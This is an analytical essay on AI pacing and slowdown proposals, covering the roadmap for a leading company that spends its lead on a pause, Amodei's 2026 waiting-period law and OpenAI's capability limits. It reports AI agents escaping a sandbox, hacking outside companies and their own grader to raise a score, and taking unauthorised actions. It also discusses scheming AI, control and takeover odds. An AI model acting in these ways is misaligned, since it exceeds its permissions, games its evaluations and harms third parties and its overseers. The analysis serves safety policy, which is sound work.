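
It's hard to predict how advanced AI will be by then, because the threshold depends on what AI is worst at. Safety research includes conceptual problems that experts disagree about and whose answers nobody can easily check. If AI becomes excellent at programming long before it can handle such problems, it will already be speeding up AI research enormously when it reaches the threshold. Larsen was 80% confident that the speed-up would be between 5 and 100 times, but said he was pretty uncertain even about that. At 5 times, the pause would come soon after the second phase began,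 while at 100 times the company would have to control far more powerful AI before the pause.

### The case for waiting until then

A month of pause produces more safety research if the AI helping with it is more capable. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt assumed that if AI makes capabilities research labour *r* times as fast, it makes safety research labour *r*^0.6 times as fast. The second number is smaller because safety work is harder to check and more confused. On that assumption, a four-month pause would produce these amounts of work:

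| Speed-up in capabilities research | Speed-up in safety research | Safety work done in four months, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.9 times | 8 months |
| 15 times | 5.1 times | 20 months |
| 100 times | 15.8 times | 63 months |

The last row probably overstates the gain, since Greenblatt expected safety research to lag slightly further behind once AI passed the 15-fold mark. Even so, a company that pauses at the start of the second phase might get eight months of work from its four-month lead, while one that waits might get several years. The company that waits would also study AI much closer to the kind it is worried about, which was Bostrom's reason for wanting time late in development.

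Greenblatt and Larsen would still stop at the threshold, although this argument seems to favour waiting even longer. Their main reason is that people would become the bottleneck. As long as the company doesn't trust its AI, someone has to understand and check the work, and a smarter AI would spend its time waiting for them. Smarter AI would also be harder to contain and, they expect, more likely to scheme unnoticed.

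Handing over to a smarter AI would also save the company little time. Redwood Research compares an AI that works 20 times as fast as people with one that works 500 times as fast. Suppose the company needs three months to prepare for the handoff, and the AI then has to do work that would take people 20 months. The slower AI finishes the work in one month, so the whole process takes four months. The faster one finishes in little more than a day, so the process takes just over three months. The company saves less than a month, and training the smarter AI could easily take that long.

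The argument also assumes, though the roadmap doesn't say so, that the risk of catastrophe before the threshold is fairly low. To use made-up numbers, suppose a company that races to the threshold and pauses there runs a 5% risk on the way and a 30% risk afterwards, for a total of 33.5%. Pausing earlier cuts the early risk to 2% but leaves less time at the threshold, so the later risk rises to 40% and the total to about 41%, which makes waiting better. But if the early risk is 25% for the company that races and 5% for the one that pauses earlier, with the same later risks, the totals are 47.5% and 43%, and the company should pause earlier.

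Greenblatt and Larsen consider the possibility that safeguards will fail before the threshold. They accept that continuing would then probably involve a substantial risk of takeover, and that a company could reasonably pause once it might not be able to control any smarter AI. They still think it would probably be safer overall to accept some early danger and save more time for the handoff. They expect safeguards to work at least up to the threshold, but they aren't sure of either judgment.

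The break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that expectation, since OpenAI's agents were presumably well below the threshold. The attack was far less serious than a takeover, and a company following the roadmap would use stronger safeguards than were normal at the time. But the early risk depends on the safeguards a company actually has in place, and a company hurrying towards the threshold has less time to build them.

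### Why some of the lead has to be left over

The pause ends when the company hands over to its AI, which it may do without any proof that the AI is safe. Redwood Research hopes that an AI can start out good enough to make each generation of successors better aligned and wiser than the last. A reasonable target would be for the first AI to have the judgement of the best human safety researchers and work on safety as sincerely as they do. Greenblatt felt fairly confident that AI could improve itself this way, but he didn't know how hard it would be to build a good enough first AI.

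The AI would still have to deal with rivals. If its alignment methods added little time or expense, it could give them to other developers, who would have little reason to refuse. If the methods added a lot, companies in a hurry wouldn't use them. The AI would then have to stay ahead of its rivals, get governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. It would also have to align its own successors. Like Karnofsky's Magma, the company therefore needs to keep some of its lead, so the roadmap advises spending most, but not all, of it on the pause.

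How much of the lead to keep is mostly guesswork. Greenblatt put the chance that a well-prepared AI would manage the remaining risks at perhaps more than 90%, even with only about a month of lead. Such an AI might run more than 30 times as fast as a person, so it could do about two and a half years of thinking in a month, though experiments and negotiations wouldn't speed up nearly as much. The same essay uses three months as an example of the lead an AI might need to get safely through a burst of self-improvement, though the AI might find ways to gain more time.

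The choice between a one-month and a three-month reserve matters more the shorter the company's lead is. A company that still has 12 months when it reaches the threshold can pause for 11 months with the smaller reserve or 9 with the larger. With four months left, it can pause for three months or one. The roadmap also covers companies with a one-month lead, which can't pause at all without using up even the smaller reserve.

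Greenblatt and Larsen would lengthen the pause if the AI looked more likely to be scheming or if preparing for the handoff was taking longer than expected, and shorten it if rivals were getting closer. In the worst case, all three happen together. The company then has to weigh the risk of the handoff against the risk of being overtaken, and as its time runs out, it may come to prefer a handoff that Redwood Research admits could be extremely risky. It might hand over to an AI it had earlier rejected, without having learned anything new about that AI.

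Greenblatt and Larsen expected real companies to raise capabilities too quickly and hand over to AI too late. Handing over sounds more frightening than training a slightly better model, and managers like to feel still in charge. But if the company keeps training better models, people will eventually be unable to follow the research, and the company will have handed over without deciding to. A company that delays too long may also find that its AI can no longer finish the remaining work in time. It would then have to spend more of its lead training a more capable AI, which would have even less time to do the work.

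Handing over deliberately is probably better than handing over by accident. But the advice could still do harm, because a company eager to resume racing would welcome the claim that waiting too long is a common mistake.

### Reasons to slow down earlier or later

A company with an unusually large lead could slow down before the threshold and still have enough time for a full pause when it got there. Greenblatt and Larsen thought this unlikely under Plan C, where the lead is a year at most.

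Poor security is a less obvious reason to slow down early. A pause uses up little of the lead if China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods. By the formula in the last section, if copying accounted for nine tenths of that progress, a six-month lead could allow a pause of up to 60 months. American companies could then move at about the speed China would manage by itself, though they would have to slow down together. This would give everyone the most time in total. The companies might never stop completely, or they might keep to that speed until the threshold and use up their lead there.

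The roadmap also describes circumstances in which the company should push past the threshold before handing over:

- It can control smarter AI, and can check the AI's work fast enough to benefit from the extra ability.
- It has strong evidence that somewhat smarter AI wouldn't scheme either, but it hasn't finished preparing for the handoff.
- It needs more capable AI for some purpose other than a handoff, such as sabotaging rivals (Plan B) or enhancing human intelligence.
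- Its leaders refuse to stop, so the safety team has to do what it can while capabilities keep rising.

Enhancing human intelligence would mainly mean simulating human brains on computers, so that people could work at the speed of AI. By the roadmap's guess, this would take three to five years after fairly powerful AI arrives and might cost trillions of dollars. The roadmap calls the idea almost hopeless under Plan C, where the lead is at most a year.

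A company's leaders could therefore decide to keep going either because they think their safeguards are excellent or because they think their position is desperate. Each reason makes sense in its own case, but allowing both makes the default threshold easy to abandon. The roadmap doesn't include an outside judge who could tell the leaders they were wrong.

### Letting rivals overtake

The company could also stop improving its AI and not resume, even after its lead ran out. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self immolation". The company would devote all its resources to safety research and preparing for a handoff, then give the results to whichever developer ended up making one.

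The company would have more time if it were willing to lose its lead. Suppose it reaches the threshold three months ahead of its rival, and the rival then takes another six months to build AI that is too dangerous to control. To stay in front, the company could pause for about two months and keep one in reserve. If it is willing to fall behind, it has nine months. Giving up first place would also make its warning hard for governments and competitors to dismiss.

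However, rivals might not use the methods the company gave them, or might use them badly. Greenblatt and Larsen thought this fairly plausible, but warned that a company should be careful with the argument because it is so convenient. They also thought chief executives would push hard to stay ahead, so stopping was very unlikely in practice. Still, they found it quite plausible that in hindsight everyone would see stopping as obviously right. They compared it with refusing to take part in the Holocaust, which was right even though the Nazis could replace anyone who refused.

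That comparison shows that some acts are wrong even if somebody else will do them, but it doesn't show that building AI in these circumstances is one of them. The company's leaders would be hoping to prevent a catastrophe and might have some chance of doing so. The practical case for stopping is easier to assess. Rivals are most likely to adopt safety methods that take little effort, and a company that stayed in the lead could share those too. If the methods take a lot of effort, rivals will mostly ignore them, and the value of stopping depends on whether rivals heed the company's warning. One reader of Clymer's plan put the chance that they would listen to such a warning from the leader at about 15%. A company with a short lead and a badly misaligned AI might reasonably accept those odds, because its chances of a safe handoff would be poor as well.

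### The authors' own odds

The roadmap warns that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even for a company that follows it. Its six authors disagree about the chance of such a takeover under Plan C. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70%, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%.

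Greenblatt and Larsen recommend the same pause but expect very different results from it, probably mostly because they disagree about what happens before the handoff. Suppose that a well-prepared AI succeeds 90% of the time, as Greenblatt guessed, and that a badly prepared one always leads to a takeover. Greenblatt's 20% estimate of takeover risk then implies that the company gets its AI ready about 89% of the time, while Larsen's 70% implies about a third of the time.

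Lifland compared the plans in a separate supplement, assuming that someone attempts each of them from early 2029. Hamamoto gives his median estimates:

| Plan | From AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed (Plan D) | About 1 year | 25% |
| The leading company burns some of its lead (Plan C) | About 1.1 years | 40% |
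| The US also regulates its own companies | About 1.5 years | 45% |
| Verified international slowdown (Plan A) | About 6 years | 72% |

Plan C adds only about five weeks to the race but raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points. Domestic regulation adds roughly another five months but only five more points. If these figures are right, most of Plan C's benefit can't come from the length of the delay. It may come from having a leader that takes safety seriously throughout, or from spending the few extra weeks at the right moment. Lifland said he was very much not confident in the precise numbers, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful, but the gap between Plan C and Plan A is too wide to dismiss for that reason.

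The scenario's version of Plan C goes badly. The leading American company grudgingly pauses when AI is about to automate its research, but its competitors catch up and China closes in. The companies then tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still move comfortably faster than China, and they start racing again. AI 2040 calls the plan "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". It argues that a few months is too short for safety teams that are small, rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

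Five of the authors also estimated how likely each plan is, giving Plan C a 10–20% chance and an outright race 25–50%, so they don't expect the leading company to be as willing as the roadmap assumes. For the same reason, under the roadmap, a company following Plan C should keep looking for a way out of it. If the company catches its AI scheming, it should tell the public, keep records that sceptical outsiders can check, and use the evidence to argue for an international slowdown. It should also prepare for governments still not acting, in which case it may have to keep using AI that it has repeatedly caught working against it.

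## The 2026 proposals to slow all frontier developers together

*AI 2040* recommends an international deal, and the alignment roadmap published alongside it is for a company that must slow down alone, without one. In the summer of 2026, people at the leading companies began asking for a way to slow all the companies at once, so that none would have to give up a lead. By the end of November, the head of one company had proposed a law to do this, and the heads of another had proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become.

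### A break-in, a letter and two pauses

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a test of hacking ability. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

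A week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reported that 1,324 people had signed by 2 August, including Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

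As Mowshowitz pointed out, the letter asked for a way to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. That probably made it easier to sign, because someone who doubts that AI will ever need to slow down can still want the option.

The "prisoner's dilemma" in Axios' headline is a situation in which two parties would both be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If OpenAI slows down, Anthropic gains by continuing, and if OpenAI continues, Anthropic loses more by slowing down than by continuing too. The same is true for OpenAI, so both continue, even if both would have preferred to slow down together.

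Anthropic had slowed down too, revealing at the start of September that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) traced the pause to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The company had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking for a test.

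Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to the security, reliability and privacy teams. Researchers who normally work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, worked on safeguards and security instead. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job.

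Neither company stopped development altogether. Both pauses followed accidents, so they give little evidence about whether a company would give up part of its lead before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic's rule for restarting was more promising because it depended on finishing the security work, not on what a rival was doing.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. He said he had changed his mind about speed because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

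Some outside evidence for his first reason soon appeared. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that METR attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

Amodei still thought that a pause in 2023 would have come too early to be useful, but he now hoped that slowing down would gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities. His plan had three steps, which didn't have to happen in strict order:

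- *Embedded evaluators.* Each company gives outside evaluators much the same access as its employees. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
- *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
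- *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to embedded evaluators. The evaluators don't slow anyone down, but they could help with the prisoner's dilemma. If a company offers to slow down when its rivals do, it needs to know whether they have, and much of the evidence is in models the rivals haven't released. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier did so verifiably. That condition would be almost impossible to meet without evaluators or something similar.

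Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An equal delay would preserve each company's commercial advantage. If three American companies were spaced two months apart and each lost four months, they would finish in the same order, still two months apart. They would earn their revenue later, but none would lose customers to another.

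The United States keeps its full lead only if China slows down by the same four months. Having less American work to copy would probably cause part of that delay, but an agreement, tighter export controls or better security would have to cause the rest. So Amodei's claim is true of all three steps together but not of the first two alone.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed within hours. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, disagreed, and officials in Washington called the idea a hoax. But the White House later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and published an accord that, according to Amodei, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

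### Why the companies can't simply agree

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a joint delay to better AI models looks a lot like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Lawfare argued that legal uncertainty already discourages companies from working together on safety, and that the problem is most severe for a coordinated pause.

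Six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

They may both be right, about different things. A company can hire evaluators, publish its safety methods or delay its own model without anyone's permission. It takes a much bigger legal risk if it promises a competitor that it will delay. Even a weak lawsuit can make lawyers wary of a meeting where the companies would discuss dates. A law avoids much of this difficulty because each company slows down to obey the government, without needing a deal with its rivals.

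### A waiting period for new models

In mid-November, the policy writer Anton Leicht thought nobody had defined what a law on pacing would require. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) compared the aim to "flattening the curve" in an epidemic, with society choosing how fast AI advances according to how much it can cope with. Leicht preferred this to a full pause, which he thought might leave the world in a worse position when development resumed. But he warned that if nobody worked out a good mechanism in advance, policymakers would choose a flawed one.

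Amodei proposed a mechanism on 30 November, in his second essay. He outlined a federal law with five parts, which Parekh says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- *Risk assessments.* Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block dangerous training, internal use or release.
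- *Embedded evaluators.* The September proposal would become compulsory.
- *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* Companies would have to wait before using a much better model to improve its successors.
- *Pacing the frontier.* The government could block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit was the most novel part. Amodei wrote that AI companies had for years used AI in small ways to improve AI, such as writing code that filters training data. At the other extreme, an AI could build its successor, which builds its own successor, with no human involvement or understanding. He thought it would be dangerous for any company to attempt this, and that the law should draw a line somewhere in between. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an expert agency could lengthen it substantially. He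 called the limit a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear power station.

The rule depends on what counts as a much better model. If a company could improve its AI in fifty steps, each too small to trigger the wait, it might never have to wait. A few weeks earlier, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had suggested that a family of models should come under the rule as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Small improvements would then add up until they triggered the rule.

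Under that design, the company sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of the model. The company can then use that version only for safety testing until the wait is over. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some faults, such as those that appear when many agents work together, take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could let a company use one version early, for instance to counter a model that was already doing damage.

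The company could keep training the model during the wait. If the rule stopped training too, a company would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. It might also accumulate better methods while it waited, and then make a sudden jump in capability.

### What Anthropic did first

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research that would make future models more capable. Safety and security staff can still use it. Parekh notes that Amodei presented this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

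The company also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the quality of its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January.

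Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Anthropic made other changes that could matter at least as much. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more, including some of its most senior people. It stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers to catch misuse. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, largely with its models' help.

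ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, when the company had been public for only 11 days. Share prices move for many reasons, so one day's trading is weak evidence, but it counts slightly against the idea that investors will always penalize a company for being careful.

### How much time these measures would gain

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how long each measure would delay more dangerous AI. Lifland published the results the day after Amodei's essay. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence would arrive.

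| What the wait delays | 14-day wait | Wait of 60 to 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The figures in the first two rows are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland also generously assumed that the legal wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

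During a wait, research slows rather than stops, because the company keeps using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company's newest model makes research 3 times as fast as people could manage alone, and its model from 60 days ago makes it 2.5 times as fast. Under a 60-day wait, the company gets about five sixths as much done, so it loses about 10 days in every 60. If AI is improving so quickly that the speed-up doubles in 60 days, the company works at half speed and loses 30 days in every 60. These losses add up over the whole period, so a 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by 126 days.

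None of this comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait gains about 2.6 days per day of waiting, and a 60-day wait gains about 2.1. If the gain per day keeps falling as waits get longer, a one-year delay would need a wait of at least six months. Amodei's proposal would let an agency extend the wait that much, but it includes no criteria for doing so.

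The six-week delay to pretraining gains the least time. Lifland estimated that it would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. It gains less than the 14-day wait because it affects only one training run, while the wait applies to every new frontier model. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can still test new methods, improve existing models and plan a better run for January.

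The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model, and a rough calculation shows how this can set its research back by only a few days. Suppose its existing models make research 3 times as fast and the new one would make it 3.2 times as fast. Working for 42 days at 3 times the normal speed instead of 3.2 loses the company 42 × (1 − 3/3.2), or about 2.6 days. It would lose more if the new model were a bigger improvement, but it would lose the full six weeks only if all its research had stopped.

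Those two or three days measure only the delay to dangerous AI. Anthropic's security staff still get six more weeks before there are new weights to steal, and its alignment researchers get the same time to prepare. If they needed that time, the six-week delay was worthwhile even though it barely slowed the race. The small effect on the race also means Anthropic gave up much less of its technical lead than "six weeks" suggests, though it may release its next product up to six weeks later.

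### OpenAI's limits on capability

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different way to slow all developers. According to The Next Web, AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise those limits over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

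A limit on capability could gain far more time than a waiting period. A 60-day wait ends whether or not the model is safe, but a limit holds until somebody has good enough safeguards, which might take years. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause also depended on adequate safeguards, but a limit would bind every company that agreed to it. Both have the same weakness, which is that somebody has to decide when the safeguards are adequate.

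The companies would also have to agree on a measure of capability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage in small pieces and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If the pieces that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Better models have lower perplexity, so each limit would be a perplexity that companies couldn't go below without approval.

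Perplexity is attractive because it takes little computation and keeps falling as models improve, whereas most tests become too easy. Parekh writes that Amodei credited OpenAI with the idea. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thought it was easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

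Kaplan's last point is a particularly serious objection to a limit on perplexity. A model can become much better at programming or hacking through practice without becoming better at predicting text. A company that had reached the limit could keep its perplexity where it was, put all its computing power into reinforcement learning and still build something dangerous. Perplexity may be useful as one of several measures, but not as the only one. Kaplan may have a motive to object, since his company competes with OpenAI, but he didn't need to publish the company's figures if he only wanted to block the idea.

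### Whether one company should go first

A law or an agreement may take a long time. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that a single company could start with a limited pause. The company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and would move the researchers to alignment and products. It would resume if no other company followed.

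The company would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition that fits every developer. Irving also doubted that a conditional promise is easier to obtain than a pause. A company that promises to stop if its rivals stop has to judge ambiguous evidence about what they are doing and why, and he thought companies rarely act on such evidence.

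A reader of StanislavKrym's post gave an argument against being the first to stop. If a company sees an 80% chance that things go well with itself in front and a 60% chance with someone else in front, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. But those odds apply to a company that drops out for good. A company two months ahead could try Irving's pause for one month and still be a month ahead if everyone ignored it. It would risk part of its lead for a chance that the others would stop too.

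Anthropic's six-week delay is a much weaker version of this. It is public and unilateral, but Anthropic neither invited others to match it nor stopped its own capabilities research. The same reader wrote that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount that autumn, so the two companies may have lost about the same amount of time without any agreement.

### Too short for some critics and too long for others

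Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thought it fell far short. He doesn't expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence within a year or two, even with help from AI. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

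He also disagreed with Amodei about how to regulate. Blocking models with inadequate safeguards requires reliable risk assessments, which he didn't think anyone could make yet. He preferred to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, one of the domestic options his group had proposed in August. He still supported the 14-day waiting period, which he thought was useful practice, but he wanted a longer one.

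Other critics object that any slowdown in the United States would help China, which wouldn't have to follow an American law. The AI Futures Project replied that China would slow down too, since it would have less American work to copy. Amodei, supported by Mowshowitz, answered that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He backed three bills to tighten controls on technology exports.

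If the American lead is eight months, and a legally required wait delays American companies by the modelled 3.5 to 5 months without delaying China, the lead would shrink to roughly 3 to 4.5 months. That is a big loss, but the United States would still be ahead. A one-year delay would put China ahead unless China slowed as well. If half of China's progress depended on American progress, the one-year delay would slow China by about six months, and the United States would still lead by about two months.

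So a short waiting period is the easiest to defend against the China objection, but it deserves Lifland's objection that it is too short. Lengthening it would answer him, but it would also increase the need for an agreement with China or much better security. Amodei's essay said little about an agreement with China, and Lifland took this to mean that Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Someone can accept that plan if they believe alignment needs one more year, but not if they believe it needs five, because the American lead would run out first.

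### Who would control the speed

A slowdown also gives power to whoever sets the pace, and the people proposing this one run the companies it would regulate. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The accusation usually means that big companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Rules that apply only near the frontier shouldn't burden those rivals, and Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stronger laws and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause.

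A better version of the objection is that if every company has to slow down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead, so a slowdown that preserves "commercial advantage" preserves Anthropic's. The company could sincerely want a slowdown for safety and still benefit from it. A government could avoid favouring the leader by slowing the most capable company more than the others, but that would weaken the leader's reason to support the law.

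The voluntary measures raise a more basic problem of trust. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next six weeks improving them anyway. Another replied that the announcement was so public that somebody inside would expose a fake delay. Embedded evaluators could be more reliable than a whistleblower, since they could check whether the company had planned a training run for November and what it did with the computing power instead.

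A government agency would be more independent, but it might use its power badly. Amodei wants a clear administrative process for blocking models, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while risk assessment is so immature, but he would still rather give the government that power than trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own gains. A waiting period requires less judgement, because an auditor can check that 60 days have passed more easily than decide whether a model is safe.

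## When the proposals would slow down, and for how long

Most of these plans would have a leader slow down for safety at some point, but the timing differs. Some slowdowns would last a few weeks, and others have no fixed end. The table leaves out Anthropic's race to the top, which doesn't include a point for slowing down.

| Proposal | Who leads, and by how much | What triggers the slowdown | What slows | For how long | Who checks | What ends it |
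|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's Magma (2022) | One company, 6–24 months | Transformative AI is close but may not be safe | Deployment | Part of the lead | Magma and an outside agency | Confidence in the AI, or a rival about to deploy |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Anthropic, with any lead or none | A model nears a danger level before its safeguards are ready | Training, release or both | No limit | Anthropic | Safeguards in place |
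| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Democracies, about 2 years | A critical moment in the intelligence explosion | AI development | Perhaps 6 months | US government | Safety work done, or China too close |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Anthropic, a "significant" lead | A "highly capable" model that no rival will soon match | Development and deployment | While the lead is significant | Anthropic, with some outside review | A strong safety argument, or a shrunken lead |
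| *AI 2040* roadmap (2026) | One company, 1–12 months | AI could take over safety research, if aligned | General capabilities | Most of the lead | The company | Handoff to AI, or a rival too close |
| US rules from the AI Futures Project (2026) | United States, 4–8 months | AI automates coding, or sooner | Capabilities research | About a year at most | Auditors inside companies | A deal with China, or China about to overtake |
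| *AI 2040*'s Plan A (2026) | United States, which gives up its lead | A deal with China | Frontier AI in both countries | About 10 years, or longer | Both countries | Alignment solved, or the deal collapses |
| Amodei's waiting period (2026) | No lead needed | A much better model | Its use in building successors | 60–90 days at first | A government agency | The date |
| OpenAI's shared limits (2026) | No lead needed | AI reaches an agreed limit | Further capabilities | No limit | Undecided | Adequate safeguards |

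In six of these cases, one company or country slows down alone, and in five of the six a rival can end the slowdown by getting too close. The exception is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which the company replaced before it had led to a long pause. So the lengths in the table depend mostly on how far behind the rivals are and very little on how long alignment would take.

### The case for waiting

A lead is more useful late in development if later models are better to study. For example, researchers who learn to catch a chatbot lying may have to start again with an AI that plans for weeks and works in teams. Later models also do more of the research themselves, which is the *AI 2040* roadmap's main reason for saving most of the lead until then.

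The evidence should be clearer too. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a defence of responsible scaling policies, argued that such policies are more credible than a general pause because they apply only when a model has abilities relevant to a specific harm. It is easier to persuade a government to stop a model that can already hack into banks than one that might learn to next year.

People who want to wait for evidence before slowing down can still do plenty to prepare. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls this preparation "building the brakes". He thinks the case for having the option to slow down is quite strong, even for people who aren't yet sure they will need it.

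### The case for slowing early

A company that plans to stop at a threshold may not notice when it gets there. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the time AI fully automates coding. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. But the group warned that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached this point, AI may have passed more dangerous ones, or the government may have changed its mind. OpenAI's troubles in the summer of 2026 illustrate the risk of noticing too late. According to Mowshowitz, the company had trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and it found out only after the models had hacked Hugging Face.

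*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares a late pause to braking near the edge of a cliff. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake sooner, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. For an AI company, weak brakes could mean safeguards that fail before the threshold, or a board that needs two months to approve a pause.

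Theft is another reason to start slowing down early. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that American companies will need nine months to make their models hard to steal. If they race and build a very dangerous model in six months, China may steal it and erase the American lead. If they take 12 months to build it, their security will be ready three months before the model is. In a case like this, slowing early would leave the United States with *more* time to slow down later.

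Slowing early also looks less dangerous if America's main lead over China is in chips, since a slowdown would leave that lead in place. Parrack (2026) argued in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that this lead will matter more as AI improves, because chips can then run more AI researchers and workers.

Slowing now is also more convincing than promising to slow later. Westover thought that rivals would doubt a company that says it will stop once things get dangerous, and that a late pause might leave too little time to negotiate.

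Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start today. Some think it would clearly be good on balance, while others think it would be neutral or slightly good. One difficulty is that an early slowdown mostly lengthens the period before AI automates coding and adds less time afterwards. They all support starting with moderate pacing, so that governments learn how to do it. They suggest starting with a rule that 5% of computing power must go to safety research, which would barely slow anyone.

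### One six-month lead, spent three ways

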